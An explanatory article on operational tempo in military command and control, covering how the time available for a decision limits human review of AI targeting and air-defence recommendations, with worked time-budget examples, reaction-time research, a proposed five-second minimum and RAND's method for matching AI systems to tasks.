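# Operational tempo in military command and control: how the time available for a decision bears on the use of AI

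## What operational tempo is and how it is measured

Operational tempo is the rate at which a military force must plan, replan and carry out its operations. It is most usefully stated as a time, such as "within four hours", which can be compared with the time a staff, a crew or a computer takes to reach a decision. The time available also limits how closely an officer can review a proposal from an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In a large operation, some officers have two days to read a proposal, argue about it and send it back, while others on the same day have two seconds and can at most press a button.

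Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, shows how shorter timescales fit within longer ones. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, the transcript of a Pentagon briefing held two days into the war, describes months and in some cases years of planning. Moving the force took about 30 days and involved hundreds of fighters, dozens of tankers, two carrier strike groups and a steady flow of munitions and fuel. The president gave the final order at 3:38 p.m. in Washington on 27 February. Less than ten hours later, more than 100 aircraft launched in one coordinated wave, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the fourth day, according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), a transcript of the next briefing, commanders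 were moving from large prearranged strike packages to bombing from directly overhead, and were using much of their surveillance capacity to hunt missile launchers, which can drive away before the next day's flying schedule takes effect. Meanwhile, Patriot and THAAD batteries (ground-based missile defences) and Navy destroyers were shooting down ballistic missiles.

An earlier Iranian attack, on Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, gives a figure for that last clock. Three days afterwards, Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the lieutenant directing the Patriot defence could expect about 120 seconds in which to succeed or fail (Caine, 2025, *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer*). Slower decisions had already determined much of what the crews could do in that time. Commanders had brought them from Korea and Japan so that the region would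 have the most capable interceptors. On the morning of the attack most people left the base, and near sunset a higher headquarters ordered the batteries to point north, without which the crews could have done little in two minutes.

### Command, decision and machine

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems a commander uses to plan, direct and adjust what forces do. US joint doctrine treats the two words separately, as Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) note in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a two-volume study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force. Command is lawful authority over subordinates, and control is the process of planning, guiding and conducting operations, which is where software is mostly used.

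Soldiers often describe a command-and-control decision with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who studied why smaller forces had beaten larger ones. In *Being Faster*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' tactics manual, a combatant first observes himself, his surroundings and the enemy, then orients by forming a mental picture of the situation. He decides on a course of action (one complete option, with forces, timing and routes) and turns it into a plan that subordinates can use. He then acts, and because the action has changed the situation, he must observe again. Each step takes time, so a tool that speeds up observation may leave the commander waiting just as long for a plan.

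Decision support is software that gathers information or proposes options while a person decides. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of AI decision support: taking in data of all kinds, generating information suited to each user's role, letting users build their own displays and reports, automating some of the steps that carry out a decision, sharing one body of knowledge among users, and passing information directly to existing systems. For an air defender, such software might report which airborne objects could be threats and which friendly units could intercept them. It may also write and transmit the order after a person has made the decision. This still counts as support if that person had enough time to decide.

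There are three ways to divide control between people and a machine that can act, such as a missile battery. Under approval before action, often called "human in the loop", the battery cannot fire until an operator agrees. Under supervised automation, or "human on the loop", it fires unless an operator stops it. Under full automation, it fires and nobody can intervene in time. Neither automatic arrangement is new. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system, both in service since the 1980s, can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch on that mode. Whether operators can then supervise depends on the time available as much as on the mode. An operator who has a minute can halt an engagement, but if there is only one second, the same mode amounts to full automation. People can then exercise control only through advance authorization,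 by setting beforehand the conditions, place and period in which the machine may act.

The popular labels blur these differences. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Epic Fury, who wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. That describes approval before action. A month later, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, in The Morung Express, quoted him as saying "Humans are always in the loop in this process", referring to sifting large amounts of information to help people decide faster. A person can be involved in that process without approving any particular shot.

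### Three meanings of tempo

Military writers use "tempo" for at least three different things, and arguments about AI and speed often slide from one to another.

RAND uses "operational tempo" to mean the time available for a task. Walsh and colleagues insist on expressing it as a rate, such as "once every few days", rather than with a general description such as "low" or "high".

For Boyd and the US Marine Corps, tempo is speed relative to an opponent. *Slightly East of New* (2010), a presentation built around Boyd's own charts, traces the idea to fighter combat and to cases such as the German Blitzkrieg of 1940. Boyd's advice was to "operate at a faster tempo or rhythm than our adversaries" or, better, to get inside their decision cycle, so that they find one's actions ambiguous and become confused. He presented his ideas mainly in briefings, and the standard edition of these is *A Discourse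 on Winning and Losing* (2018). The Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* takes a similar approach. It defines tempo as speed over time, calls it a weapon, and holds that speed matters relative to the enemy rather than in absolute terms. A later chapter, on the conduct of war, extends manoeuvre from space to time, with the aim of a faster "operating tempo" than the enemy's.

The tactics manual gives two examples of relative speed. In the Korean War the MiG-15 climbed and accelerated faster than the American F-86 and held a better sustained turn, yet American pilots shot down about ten opponents for each loss. The U.S. Marine Corps credits the F-86's powered hydraulic controls, which let its pilot change from one manoeuvre to the next more quickly, and its bubble canopy, which let him see sooner that a change was needed. In the Falklands in 1982 British troops moved slowly over bad ground in terrible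 weather, carrying much of their equipment on their backs. They still had the advantage in speed because the Argentine forces hardly moved once in position. If tempo were measured by the time available for each task, neither army would score high. Although its slogans favour haste, the doctrine also warns defenders against counterattacking too soon and says that nobody can sustain top speed for long.

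"OPTEMPO", the everyday abbreviation, generally means how hard units are worked, measured in sorties flown or days deployed. *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* (Lopez, 2026) reports troops asking for a higher operational tempo, by which they meant more work. If a fighter squadron goes from three sorties per aircraft each day to six, its OPTEMPO doubles. The Marine Corps would also call the squadron faster in its effect on the enemy, but each pilot still has the same amount of time to evade a missile.

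From here on, tempo means the time a task allows. This is the only one of the three meanings that a commander can use to judge whether a person could have checked what a machine proposed.

### The RAND scale

Walsh and colleagues turned this meaning into a five-point scale, with an example for each level.

| Rating | Response needed within | RAND's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weeks or longer | A division plans routine resupply missions that take place every two weeks |
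| 1 | Days | The planning cycle for an air tasking order, the document that sets out a day's flights, takes several days |
| 2 | Hours | A cell plans a rescue mission that must be ready within hours |
| 3 | Minutes | An air and missile defence planner must coordinate and execute a response within minutes of detecting a threat |
| 4 | Seconds or less | A pilot responds to an adversary's manoeuvres from moment to moment |

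According to a note to the scale, level 4 also includes processes that run in microseconds and need machines to respond to machines, such as cyber attack, detection and mitigation. This makes the top level extremely wide. One second is a million times longer than one microsecond, whereas two weeks is only about 20,000 times longer than one minute, and that range takes in levels 0 to 3. The width is a defect when deciding what to leave to people, because level 4 includes both decisions that allow ten seconds, in which a trained operator can do something useful, and decisions that allow a microsecond, in which the operator can do nothing.

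The researchers then had military officers rate ten C2 processes as part of a method for matching AI systems to military problems. The researchers chose the processes to cover a range of services, levels of command and stages of air planning. The table gives the scores for tempo and for the rate at which the environment changes, where a higher number means faster change.

| Process | What it involves | Tempo | Environment change |
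|---|---|---|---|
| Army intelligence preparation of the battlefield | Collecting and organising intelligence for planners | 1 | 3 |
| Army military decision-making process | Planning by units that have a command staff | 1 | 3 |
| Master air attack plan (MAAP) | Matching aircraft and weapons to missions and times | 2 | 2 |
| Operational assessment | Judging how well the day's air operations worked | 2 | 1 |
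| Tomahawk planning | Planning a cruise missile's launch and flight so that it arrives on time | 2 | 1 |
| Troop leading procedures | Army planning at lower levels of command | 2 | 3 |
| Nuclear retargeting | Replanning to destroy enemy nuclear forces before they launch | 3 | 4 |
| Personnel recovery | Locating isolated personnel and confirming their identity | 3 | 1 |
| Reallocating surveillance | Replanning reconnaissance as new requests arrive | 3 | 2 |
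| Sensor management | Controlling the sensors aboard an AWACS radar aircraft | 3 | 3 |

None of the ten processes scored 0 or 4 for tempo, but some C2 processes do run over weeks or in seconds. The ten leave out routine resupply, cyber defence and the final moments of a missile interception. Walsh and colleagues say that tactical processes such as manoeuvring an aircraft may run faster than anything they rated. In sensor management, the equipment limits how fast the process can run, because the radar takes time to deliver its returns and the crew must correlate several of them before a track appears.

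The scores are also less certain than they look in a table, because only one serving or retired officer, with at least two years' experience of the job, rated each process. The interviewer asked for examples from the officer's own work, then showed the scale and asked for a score. Walsh and colleagues could not test whether a second officer would have agreed, and they call for research on this. (They used two raters for each of the ten games they rated as a comparison, and the two scores were always equal or adjacent.) A second officer's ratings would probably still show a two-point difference, such as the one between Army staff planning and sensor management, but might not show a one-point difference.

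The score also depends heavily on how much of the work the rater is considering. The scale's example of a 1 is the cycle that produces an air tasking order, which nominally takes 72 hours, but the MAAP, one stage of that cycle, scored 2. MAAP planners work in two shifts over 24 hours. Similarly, the scale's example of a 2 is planning a rescue, but locating and identifying the person to be rescued scored 3. None of these scores is a mistake, because a long task contains shorter ones, and a real task, unlike a game of blitz chess, can have a range of tempos rather than one.

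The tempo scores for games cast doubt on treating speed as the main case for AI. All ten games, from noughts and crosses to the strategy game StarCraft II, scored 3 or 4 for tempo. They averaged 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the C2 processes. Tempo was the only one of the study's ten characteristics on which the games averaged higher. The military tasks were harder for other reasons, including noisy information, scarce data and the lives at stake.

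### Changing conditions, and the two halves of a mission

Tempo differs from the rate at which the environment changes, though the two are easy to confuse. Walsh and colleagues define that rate as how long it takes for conditions to change so much that past tactics and learning are out of date. A planner might expect knowledge of a region to stay valid for at least two weeks but probably not more than a month, and the next decision could still be due in a minute or in several days.

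A task can score high for tempo and low for change, or the reverse. Personnel recovery scored 3 for tempo and 1 for change. The crew has only minutes, but the problem changes little from year to year, so people can rehearse it and write procedures in advance. Army staff planning scored 1 for tempo and 3 for change. The staff has days, but conditions keep shifting, so software trained on last season's operations may give stale advice, though officers have time to notice. Nuclear retargeting scored 3 and 4, which leaves little time to notice stale advice and makes it harder to prepare in advance. Chess under a time limit scored 3 and 0 because its rules and board never change, which is part of why success at it carries over poorly to a headquarters.

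Planning and execution can take very different amounts of time within a single mission. The RAND study describes an operation that needs 12 hours to plan and another 24 to execute. The gap was far larger for the American strike in June 2025 on Fordo, Iran's underground nuclear site. An officer of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency began studying the site in 2009 and, by Caine's account, spent more than 15 years on that one target with a colleague. In the days before the attack, the Iranians covered the ventilation shafts with concrete, and the planners had to adjust years of work within days. They had decided how to respond to a failure long before any crew could face one. They assigned six weapons to each of two shafts: one to break the cap, four to go down the shaft, and a sixth in case an earlier weapon or aircraft failed.

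People and machines divide the work in the same way with Tomahawk missiles. The officer who rated Tomahawk planning gave it a 2, the rating for a timescale of hours, and the planner mainly sets the route's waypoints. After launch, early versions corrected their course without human input by comparing the ground below with maps stored in memory.

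## Working out how much time a decision has

A crew with two minutes before a missile lands has less than two minutes to decide what to do, because some of that time passes before anyone sees the missile and some is taken up by reports, orders and the interceptor's flight. The remainder is the time budget, which a staff can usually estimate before an operation begins.

The staff works backwards from the last moment at which the action would still help, which can come well before the harm itself. A strike on a mobile launcher is useless once the launcher has driven off, even if the launcher will not fire again for hours. The staff then subtracts three delays from the time between the event and that last useful moment. Detection lasts from the event until it appears as something a person can use, such as a track on a screen. Communication covers getting the report to the person who decides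 and the order to whoever carries it out. Execution runs from the order to its effect. The lieutenant at Al Udeid therefore had fewer than 120 seconds in which to decide.

Any overrun in these delays reduces the time for deciding, so the staff should use slow but realistic values instead of averages. Sometimes the delays leave no time to decide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US forces fitted thousands of vehicles with Blue Force Tracker, a satellite device that shows friendly positions on a map. According to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2017), the updates often came up to five minutes late, though a later version is ten times faster. A vehicle moving at 30 km/h covers 2.5 km in five minutes. If an officer relying on that map had to act within four minutes of an event, a five-minute delay left no time to decide, and faster software at headquarters could not have changed that.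 The decision had to be made by someone closer to the event or made in advance.

### A ship and a low-flying missile

Take a warship whose radar stands 20 m above the sea and a missile that flies at 5 m. The curve of the earth hides the missile at first, however good the radar. It comes into view at a distance of about

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The square roots are 4.47 and 2.24, so d is about 27.6 km.

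Suppose the radar needs 10 seconds to form a track, and an interceptor averaging 900 m/s must hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The missile then has 22.6 km to fly before it reaches the 5 km limit, and the interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to get there.

| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Flight from the horizon to 5 km | 75.5 s | 25.2 s |
| Less forming a track | 10 s | 10 s |
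| Less the interceptor's flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Time budget | 59.9 s | 9.6 s |
| Budget per missile if eight arrive at once | 7.5 s | 1.2 s |

The faster missile travels three times as fast but leaves less than a sixth of the time for deciding, because the radar and the interceptor take as long as before. A small delay also matters far more against it. If the track takes 15 seconds to form instead of 10, the crew still has 55 seconds against the slow missile but only 4.6 against the fast one. The table's figures also apply only if everyone needed for the decision is aboard. If the captain must ask a headquarters ashore and the exchange takes 20 seconds, 40 seconds remain against the slow missile, but the answer arrives too late against the fast one.

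The time available for a decision also depends on what the crew wants to be able to do next. Suppose the captain wants time for a second shot if the first misses, and the crew needs 10 seconds to see the miss and fire again. If the missile flies at 300 m/s, the first decision must then come within about 39 seconds instead of 60. At 900 m/s, a second shot is impossible, because even if the crew fires the moment the track appears, the first interceptor meets the missile too late for the crew to launch another.

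Detecting the missile earlier helps more than deciding faster. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 m has a horizon of about 235 km for the same missile. If it can distinguish the missile from the waves at that range and pass the track to the ship, the time available grows to more than 12 minutes against the slow missile and about four against the fast one, minus the time taken to send the track.

The last row of the table assumes that one officer handles the missiles one by one. A second officer would double the time for each, provided the two can divide the raid without confusion. One officer could instead approve a single response to all eight. That restores the full minute, or the full ten seconds, but the officer then approves a rule for the group and the machine applies it to each missile. If one of the eight tracks is a friendly aircraft, the officer is less likely to notice.

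### How long people need

Pressing a button when something appears is about as fast as a person can respond. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) timed 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65 as they pressed a mouse button each time a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The adults took 231 milliseconds on average, including about 18 milliseconds of equipment delay, and each year of age added roughly half a millisecond. An operator who has to work out whether to press "stop" needs longer, because the people in the study knew what was coming and had nothing to choose.

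Experts can take in a surprising amount at a glance. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a 1988 experiment in which radiologists who saw an X-ray image for a quarter of a second found 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98% and 74%. The time limit reduced detection most for the subtle cancers, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a quick human check on a machine, because unclear cases most need checking.

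Recognizing a whole situation usually takes seconds to a minute. For the US Army, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire commanders with an average of 23 years' experience. Each described one unusual fire, and the interviewers went through 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. At more than 80% of these points, the commander recognized a familiar type of situation and took the action that normally suits it. There was any sign of comparing options side by side at fewer than 12% of them, and the commanders rarely felt that they were choosing.

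Fire commanders make 80% of these decisions in under a minute, according to a later book by Klein quoted in Fire Engineering's *Fireground Command Decisions*. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* puts the share at 78%, with some made in less than 30 seconds. The times in the original study are estimates that interviewees gave afterwards, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Deciding this way also depends on having seen something similar before. An officer with 23 years' experience of aircraft may have no experience of the unusual ways a new piece of software fails.

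Weighing alternatives is slower because it means judging every option on every criterion. Comparing three courses of action on four criteria takes 12 judgements, or two minutes at ten seconds each, before anyone discusses the result. When Klein and colleagues looked for earlier research on time pressure, they found only three relevant studies. In two of these, people trained in formal decision methods did better when they had enough time, but there was no evidence that the methods helped under a time limit. An officer given three scored options and 30 seconds to decide is therefore likely to choose the one the software scored highest.

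### The five-second proposal

Many weapon decisions fall in the range of roughly two to ten seconds, between the time needed to react and the time needed to recognize a situation. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but sets no minimum time. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set one. Its paper *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the resulting engagement. The rule would cover decisions against people and against "platforms" such as ships and vehicles, where time is not critical. It would exempt defences against incoming projectiles. Commanders could waive it for operational need, and the services could require a longer wait.

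Viteznik bases her five-second figure on three others. Below about three seconds, she argues, drivers taking back control from an automated car cannot build even minimal awareness of what is around them. Their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds and then levels off. Her upper limit of ten seconds comes from research in which soldiers were worse at telling friend from foe when position updates arrived about that late. But that research concerned delayed data, which are out of date when they arrive, whereas an officer who thinks for ten seconds in front of a live screen can still see where everything is.

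The driving figures closely match the results of Lu and colleagues, who showed 34 licensed drivers animated clips of a three-lane road with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each one, the drivers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own. Their accuracy on the number of cars did not improve significantly beyond seven seconds. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to 12 seconds, and their judgement of speed was still improving at 20. Seven seconds was enough to count the cars, but drivers need longer to judge speed, which they must know to predict where the cars will go.

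The evidence for three seconds is weaker. In a pilot test, seven people pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over. Twelve seconds was generally enough for them, and three was the minimum. In the main experiment, the drivers' errors about which lane a car was in stopped shrinking after three seconds. Nobody saw a clip of between three and seven seconds, so the experiment has no result for five. The drivers' sense of having had enough time was not clearly related to how well they did, so an operator's report that five seconds felt sufficient would be weak evidence that it was.

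These drivers only had to describe the road. In a later experiment, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020, *Take over!*) also asked 32 people what they would do: nothing, steer left, steer right or brake. After watching for three to nine seconds, they chose correctly about 95% of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75–80% when a stationary car blocked their lane. After one second they did badly at both. Watching for longer did little to improve their choices when the lane was blocked, probably because the cars that closed off an escape route became apparent only near the end. The participants then had up to five more seconds to answer and took about two on average, so a decision based on a three-second look took about five seconds in total.

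This is the best support for ARI's number, but it also shows that people can choose the right action without being able to say afterwards what made it right. When a car blocked the left lane and people correctly steered right, 31% of them omitted that car when they rebuilt the scene. An approval log would not reveal this gap because it would record only the action.

Studies in which drivers take the wheel point to longer times. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles. One large analysis put the average time to a driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake at 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers are much slower than average, so a limit based on the average is too short for many people. Of 11 example studies listed in the review, one recommends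 giving drivers five seconds and the other ten recommend seven to 15. The recommended budgets are on average six seconds longer than drivers took to respond. Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget suits every driver and road. They suggest predicting how long the driver needs and adding a buffer that is not too large, because drivers can mistake a very early warning for a false alarm.

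A weapon operator should in some ways be quicker than a driver. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, De Winter and colleagues (2019) found that people responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the experiment, were not using a handheld device, or got an alert by sound or vibration. Military operators practise, and many will have watched a track for minutes before the machine recommends anything.

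The driving studies have no equivalent of the operator's harder task, which is judging whether a blip is hostile. A driver can see that an object is a car and only has to avoid it. An operator may be relying on a radio signal that the software has attached to the wrong ship, an error that can't be found by looking at the blip. Checking means opening another display or asking another unit, and either alone can take five seconds. A driver in doubt can also brake, which is fairly safe. Holding fire is safe when the target is a parked truck, but it may be fatal when the target is a missile. Lu and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that their test mainly measured perception and did not require people to grasp which cars mattered. In Viteznik's own military example, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. The operator had less than ten seconds, which Viteznik accepts was not enough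 for a trained person to override the system.

The driving evidence supports a ban on one-second approvals. It does not show that five seconds is enough for a sound judgement about a target, and most of it suggests that more time is needed. The proposal's scope is also odd. It applies by default where time is not critical, and in those cases a commander could usually take a minute or even ten. Where a five-second delay would be a serious disadvantage, the exemptions and the waiver apply.

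### Machine time and message time

Machines can be much faster. ARI notes that active protection systems such as Trophy, which destroy rockets fired at a vehicle, work in milliseconds. That is too fast for a crew member with a reaction time of 231 milliseconds to take part. But a fast computer still has to wait for data from its sensors, as it does aboard an AWACS aircraft.

Large language models, the kind of AI that writes and summarizes text, are slow by comparison because they produce an answer piece by piece. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. A 300-word assessment of a target is about 400 tokens and takes four seconds. If the model first writes 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the assessment does not begin for a minute. An officer who reads 240 words a minute then needs 75 seconds to read it. A staff that has an afternoon to decide has enough time for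 this. Against the missile flying at 900 m/s, the same officer would have time to read fewer than 40 words, with no time left to do anything else.

Running the model at a distant site adds delay. If a request goes to a data centre through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, and the answer returns the same way, the signals take roughly half a second at the speed of light. Congested or jammed links take longer. A planner would not notice half a second, but it would use up a twentieth of the time available to the crew facing the fast missile.

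### Dividing the time among decisions

A time budget for one decision says little about a day with hundreds of them. The average time available for each is

time per decision = reviewers × period ÷ number of decisions

If ten officers had been on duty throughout the first day of Operation Epic Fury to review 1,000 targets, each target would have had 14.4 minutes of one officer's attention. Much of the planning took place over the preceding months, so the actual review period was far longer. If software had raised the number of targets to 10,000 and nobody had added officers, each target would have had 86 seconds. The same formula gives the number of officers a commander needs. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets a day requires seven officers on duty around the clock, or 21 in total if they work eight-hour shifts without a break.

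These are averages, and work tends to arrive in bursts. If half the day's targets come up within two hours, the ten officers have 2.4 minutes for each. If two officers must examine every target, that falls to 1.2 minutes.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, raised this problem at a congressional hearing in September 2026. She questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time to prevent harm, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers. ARI's rule would not prevent the situation she described. If ten recommendations reach one operator together, all ten five-second windows can run at the same time, so every engagement complies with the rule even though the operator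 has had only half a second for each. A minimum time works only if there is also a limit on how many decisions one person may receive.

### What a faster step saves

Commanders often adopt AI to shorten the whole process from finding a target to striking it, and the gain depends on which step gets faster. If a share p of the total time becomes s times as fast, and the steps follow one another, then

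overall speed-up = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a strike takes 30 minutes from first sighting to impact, and an officer spends three of those minutes deciding, so p is 0.1. If a machine decides instantly, the strike still takes 27 minutes, a speed-up of 1.11. Suppose instead that searching imagery takes 15 of the 30 minutes and software makes it three times as fast. The strike then takes 20 minutes, a speed-up of 1.5, and the officer still has three minutes to decide.

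The officer's decision takes a larger share of the total time when the other steps are short. Against the missile at 900 m/s, an officer who used the whole budget would take 9.6 of the 25.2 seconds between the horizon and the last useful point, or 38%. Removing the officer would save a large part of the total, so the argument for doing so is much stronger than in the 30-minute strike.

Time saved in other steps can be used to give the officer longer to decide, rather than to strike sooner. If the target will stay where it is for the full 30 minutes, saving ten minutes in the search could give the officer 13 minutes to decide instead of three.

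## Choosing between advice, supervised automation and full automation

A staff that knows how much time it has must still choose which kind of software suits the task and whether that software may act without a person's agreement. Walsh and colleagues devised a scoring method for the first choice, but the second depends largely on factors their method leaves out.

### RAND's matching method

The method has four steps.

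1. Rate the task from 0 to 4 on ten characteristics: tempo, rate of environment change, complexity, difficulty of splitting it into parts, scarcity of data, noise, unpredictable results, unclear goals, missing information, and stakes.
2. Rate the AI system from 0 to 4 on eight capabilities.
3. Take each pair of a characteristic and a capability that experts judged critical, and multiply the two ratings.
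4. Add up the products.

The table defines the capabilities and marks the ones that the experts judged critical for a task with a high tempo.

| Capability | Meaning | Critical at high tempo? |
|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | How slowly the time and memory needed grow with the size of the problem | Yes |
| Data efficiency | How few examples the system needs in training | No |
| Soundness | Whether every answer is a valid one | Yes |
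| Optimality | How close the answers come to the best possible | No |
| Robustness | Whether the system copes sensibly with the unexpected | Yes |
| Learning | Whether it improves with training or experience | No |
| Explainability | Whether an expert can understand why it gave an answer | No, but opinions differed widely |
| Assuredness | Whether an expert can establish that it works as intended | Yes |

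The experts were 49 AI researchers, most from federally funded research centres and government laboratories. They rated all 80 pairs on a nine-point scale, and the 36 pairs with a median above 6.5 were treated as critical. Only 25 of the 49 stayed for the final round, but the group's ratings had hardly changed since the first. The panel disagreed on eight pairs at first and three at the end. Walsh and colleagues take this as growing consensus, though the departure of nearly half the panel could also have reduced the disagreement.

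The experts' comments on tempo are more useful than their ratings. They chose computational efficiency because a fast task obviously needs a fast answer. They wanted soundness, robustness and assuredness mostly because nobody would have time to check the output. If nobody can check a system during the operation, somebody has to check it beforehand. Four experts, however, preferred quick, rough answers to guaranteed ones, and four thought that fast tasks tend to be narrow, which makes robustness less important. Twenty dismissed optimality because there might be no time to find the best answer.

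Thirteen experts thought explanations would be useful but might not be feasible when a decision is due quickly, and two warned that producing them could take up computing time. Three thought explainability was extremely important, because an officer who trusts a system spends less time checking it. Much of this disagreement is about when somebody reads the explanation. An officer with ten seconds to decide can't read one, but the officers who approved the system a month earlier could, and investigators can afterwards. The argument from trust is weaker, because checking less is a gain only if a convincing explanation reliably indicates a correct answer.

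### The air plan scores

Walsh and colleagues tried the method on the master air attack plan (MAAP) with two programs. One is an exact solver that uses mixed-integer programming. Planners write the aircraft, missions and limits as constraints, and the solver searches for the assignment with the highest total value, skipping any branch that cannot beat the best plan found so far. The other program applies a quick rule, filling missions in order of priority until the aircraft run out.

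Suppose four aircraft are available. The top mission needs all four and is worth 10, and the next two need two aircraft each and are worth 8 apiece. The quick rule assigns all four aircraft to the top mission, for a total value of 10, while the solver assigns them to the other two, for a total of 16.

The quick rule scored 199 and the solver 176. Each capability's weight is the sum of the task's ratings on the characteristics that make that capability critical. Tempo, environment change and complexity all make computational efficiency critical, and the MAAP rated 2 on each, so efficiency has a weight of 6. Only high stakes make optimality critical, and the MAAP rated 3 on that characteristic, so optimality has a weight of 3.

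| Capability | Weight | Solver | Quick rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | 6 | 0 × 6 = 0 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Explainability | 8 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 4 × 8 = 32 |
| Optimality | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| The other five together | | 140 | 140 |
| Total | | 176 | 199 |

A gap of 23 points is too small to rely on. The researchers gave the solver 0 for computational efficiency and explained that its running time grows polynomially with the number of variables, but on their own scale polynomial growth earns a 1. They gave the quick rule 4 and described its growth as linear or less, and linear growth earns a 2. With those ratings the scores are 182 and 187. (In the worst case such a solver's time grows exponentially, which would justify the 0.)

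The result also depends surprisingly little on tempo. If the staff had weeks instead of hours, the tempo rating would fall from 2 to 0, but the quick rule would still win by 171 to 156, even though a solver's slowness would then matter little.

Another weakness is that adding the products lets a system's strengths make up for a fatal flaw. A system that cannot answer before the deadline is useless, but the pair that links tempo to computational efficiency is worth only 16 points, even at the highest tempo. A staff using the method should first set a pass mark for each capability it can't do without, and score only the systems that pass.

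### The odd result in chess

Alpha-beta pruning is an old technique that looks ahead through moves and replies and ignores lines of play that a competent opponent would refute. It scored 85 for chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned from tens of thousands of years of simulated games against itself, is the stronger player but scored 33.

Assuredness accounts for 32 of the 52 points separating alpha-beta pruning and AlphaZero. An expert can verify alpha-beta pruning by checking its model and rules of thumb, but cannot formally verify AlphaZero. Playing strength doesn't affect the scores, because only high stakes call for optimality and chess was rated 0 for stakes. When Walsh and colleagues raised the stakes to 4, the gap widened, with scores of 149 and 61, because high stakes also call for explainability and assuredness. They defend the result on the grounds that AlphaZero has proved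 itself only in games, while the method is meant for AI in the real world.

That is a good reason to value assuredness, but AlphaZero is still the system to choose for winning a game of chess. The score mostly measures how easily an organisation could check a system and put it to use. Measuring how well the system does the job takes a separate test, and the later steps of the full RAND procedure include choosing performance measures and running trials. The score is best used to find weaknesses before a trial.

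### What current models would change

RAND shared its results with the Air Force in March 2020, so its ratings of AI systems are out of date. None of the ten systems it rated was a general-purpose language model. The four that learned from data averaged 0 for assuredness and 0.8 for data efficiency, while the other six averaged 3.3 and 3.7.

Several of those ratings would now change. AlphaZero had to train separately for each game, but a current language model can attempt an unfamiliar planning task from written instructions and a few examples. It can also explain its plan in ordinary language, though the explanation may not match the computation that produced the plan. Assuredness has changed least, because nobody can verify such a model by reading its rules.

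In the MAAP scores, learning has a weight of 11 and assuredness a weight of 13. Both of RAND's programs rated 0 for learning and 4 for assuredness. A model with the opposite ratings would gain 44 points for learning and lose 52 for assuredness, so even a perfect rating for learning would not make up for the inability to verify the model.

A staff can avoid this trade by dividing the work. The language model turns the commander's guidance into constraints, officers check them, and the exact solver produces a plan that satisfies them. The officers verify a list of constraints instead of a neural network, though a long list will also take time. Walsh and colleagues also recommended hybrid systems, because no single system they rated had every capability.

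### Why tempo alone is not enough

Two decisions with the same time budget can call for opposite answers on whether software may act alone. The crew of a radar aircraft might have one minute to change the radar's mode, and the commander of a missile battery might have one minute to decide whether to fire at an unidentified aircraft. If software picks the wrong radar mode, the picture gets worse until the crew switches back, but nobody can undo the result if it fires at an airliner.

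A rough calculation shows where tempo comes in. Let p be the chance that the machine's proposed action is wrong, q the share of wrong actions that a person would catch in the time available, and C the cost of a wrong action. Let D be the cost of waiting for that person, including the cost of any correct actions the person blocks by mistake. Review is worthwhile when

p × q × C > D

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 100 decisions and a wrong action causes 1,000 units of harm. A reviewer who has a minute catches half the errors and so prevents 5 units of harm per decision on average. If waiting for the review causes 2 units, the review is worthwhile. In two seconds the same reviewer catches only 5% of the errors and prevents 0.5 units, which doesn't justify the same harm from waiting. But if a wrong action causes 10,000 units of harm, even the two-second check prevents 5. Tempo changes the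 share of errors the reviewer catches and the harm caused by waiting, but the staff still has to know how often the machine is wrong and how much harm a wrong action causes.

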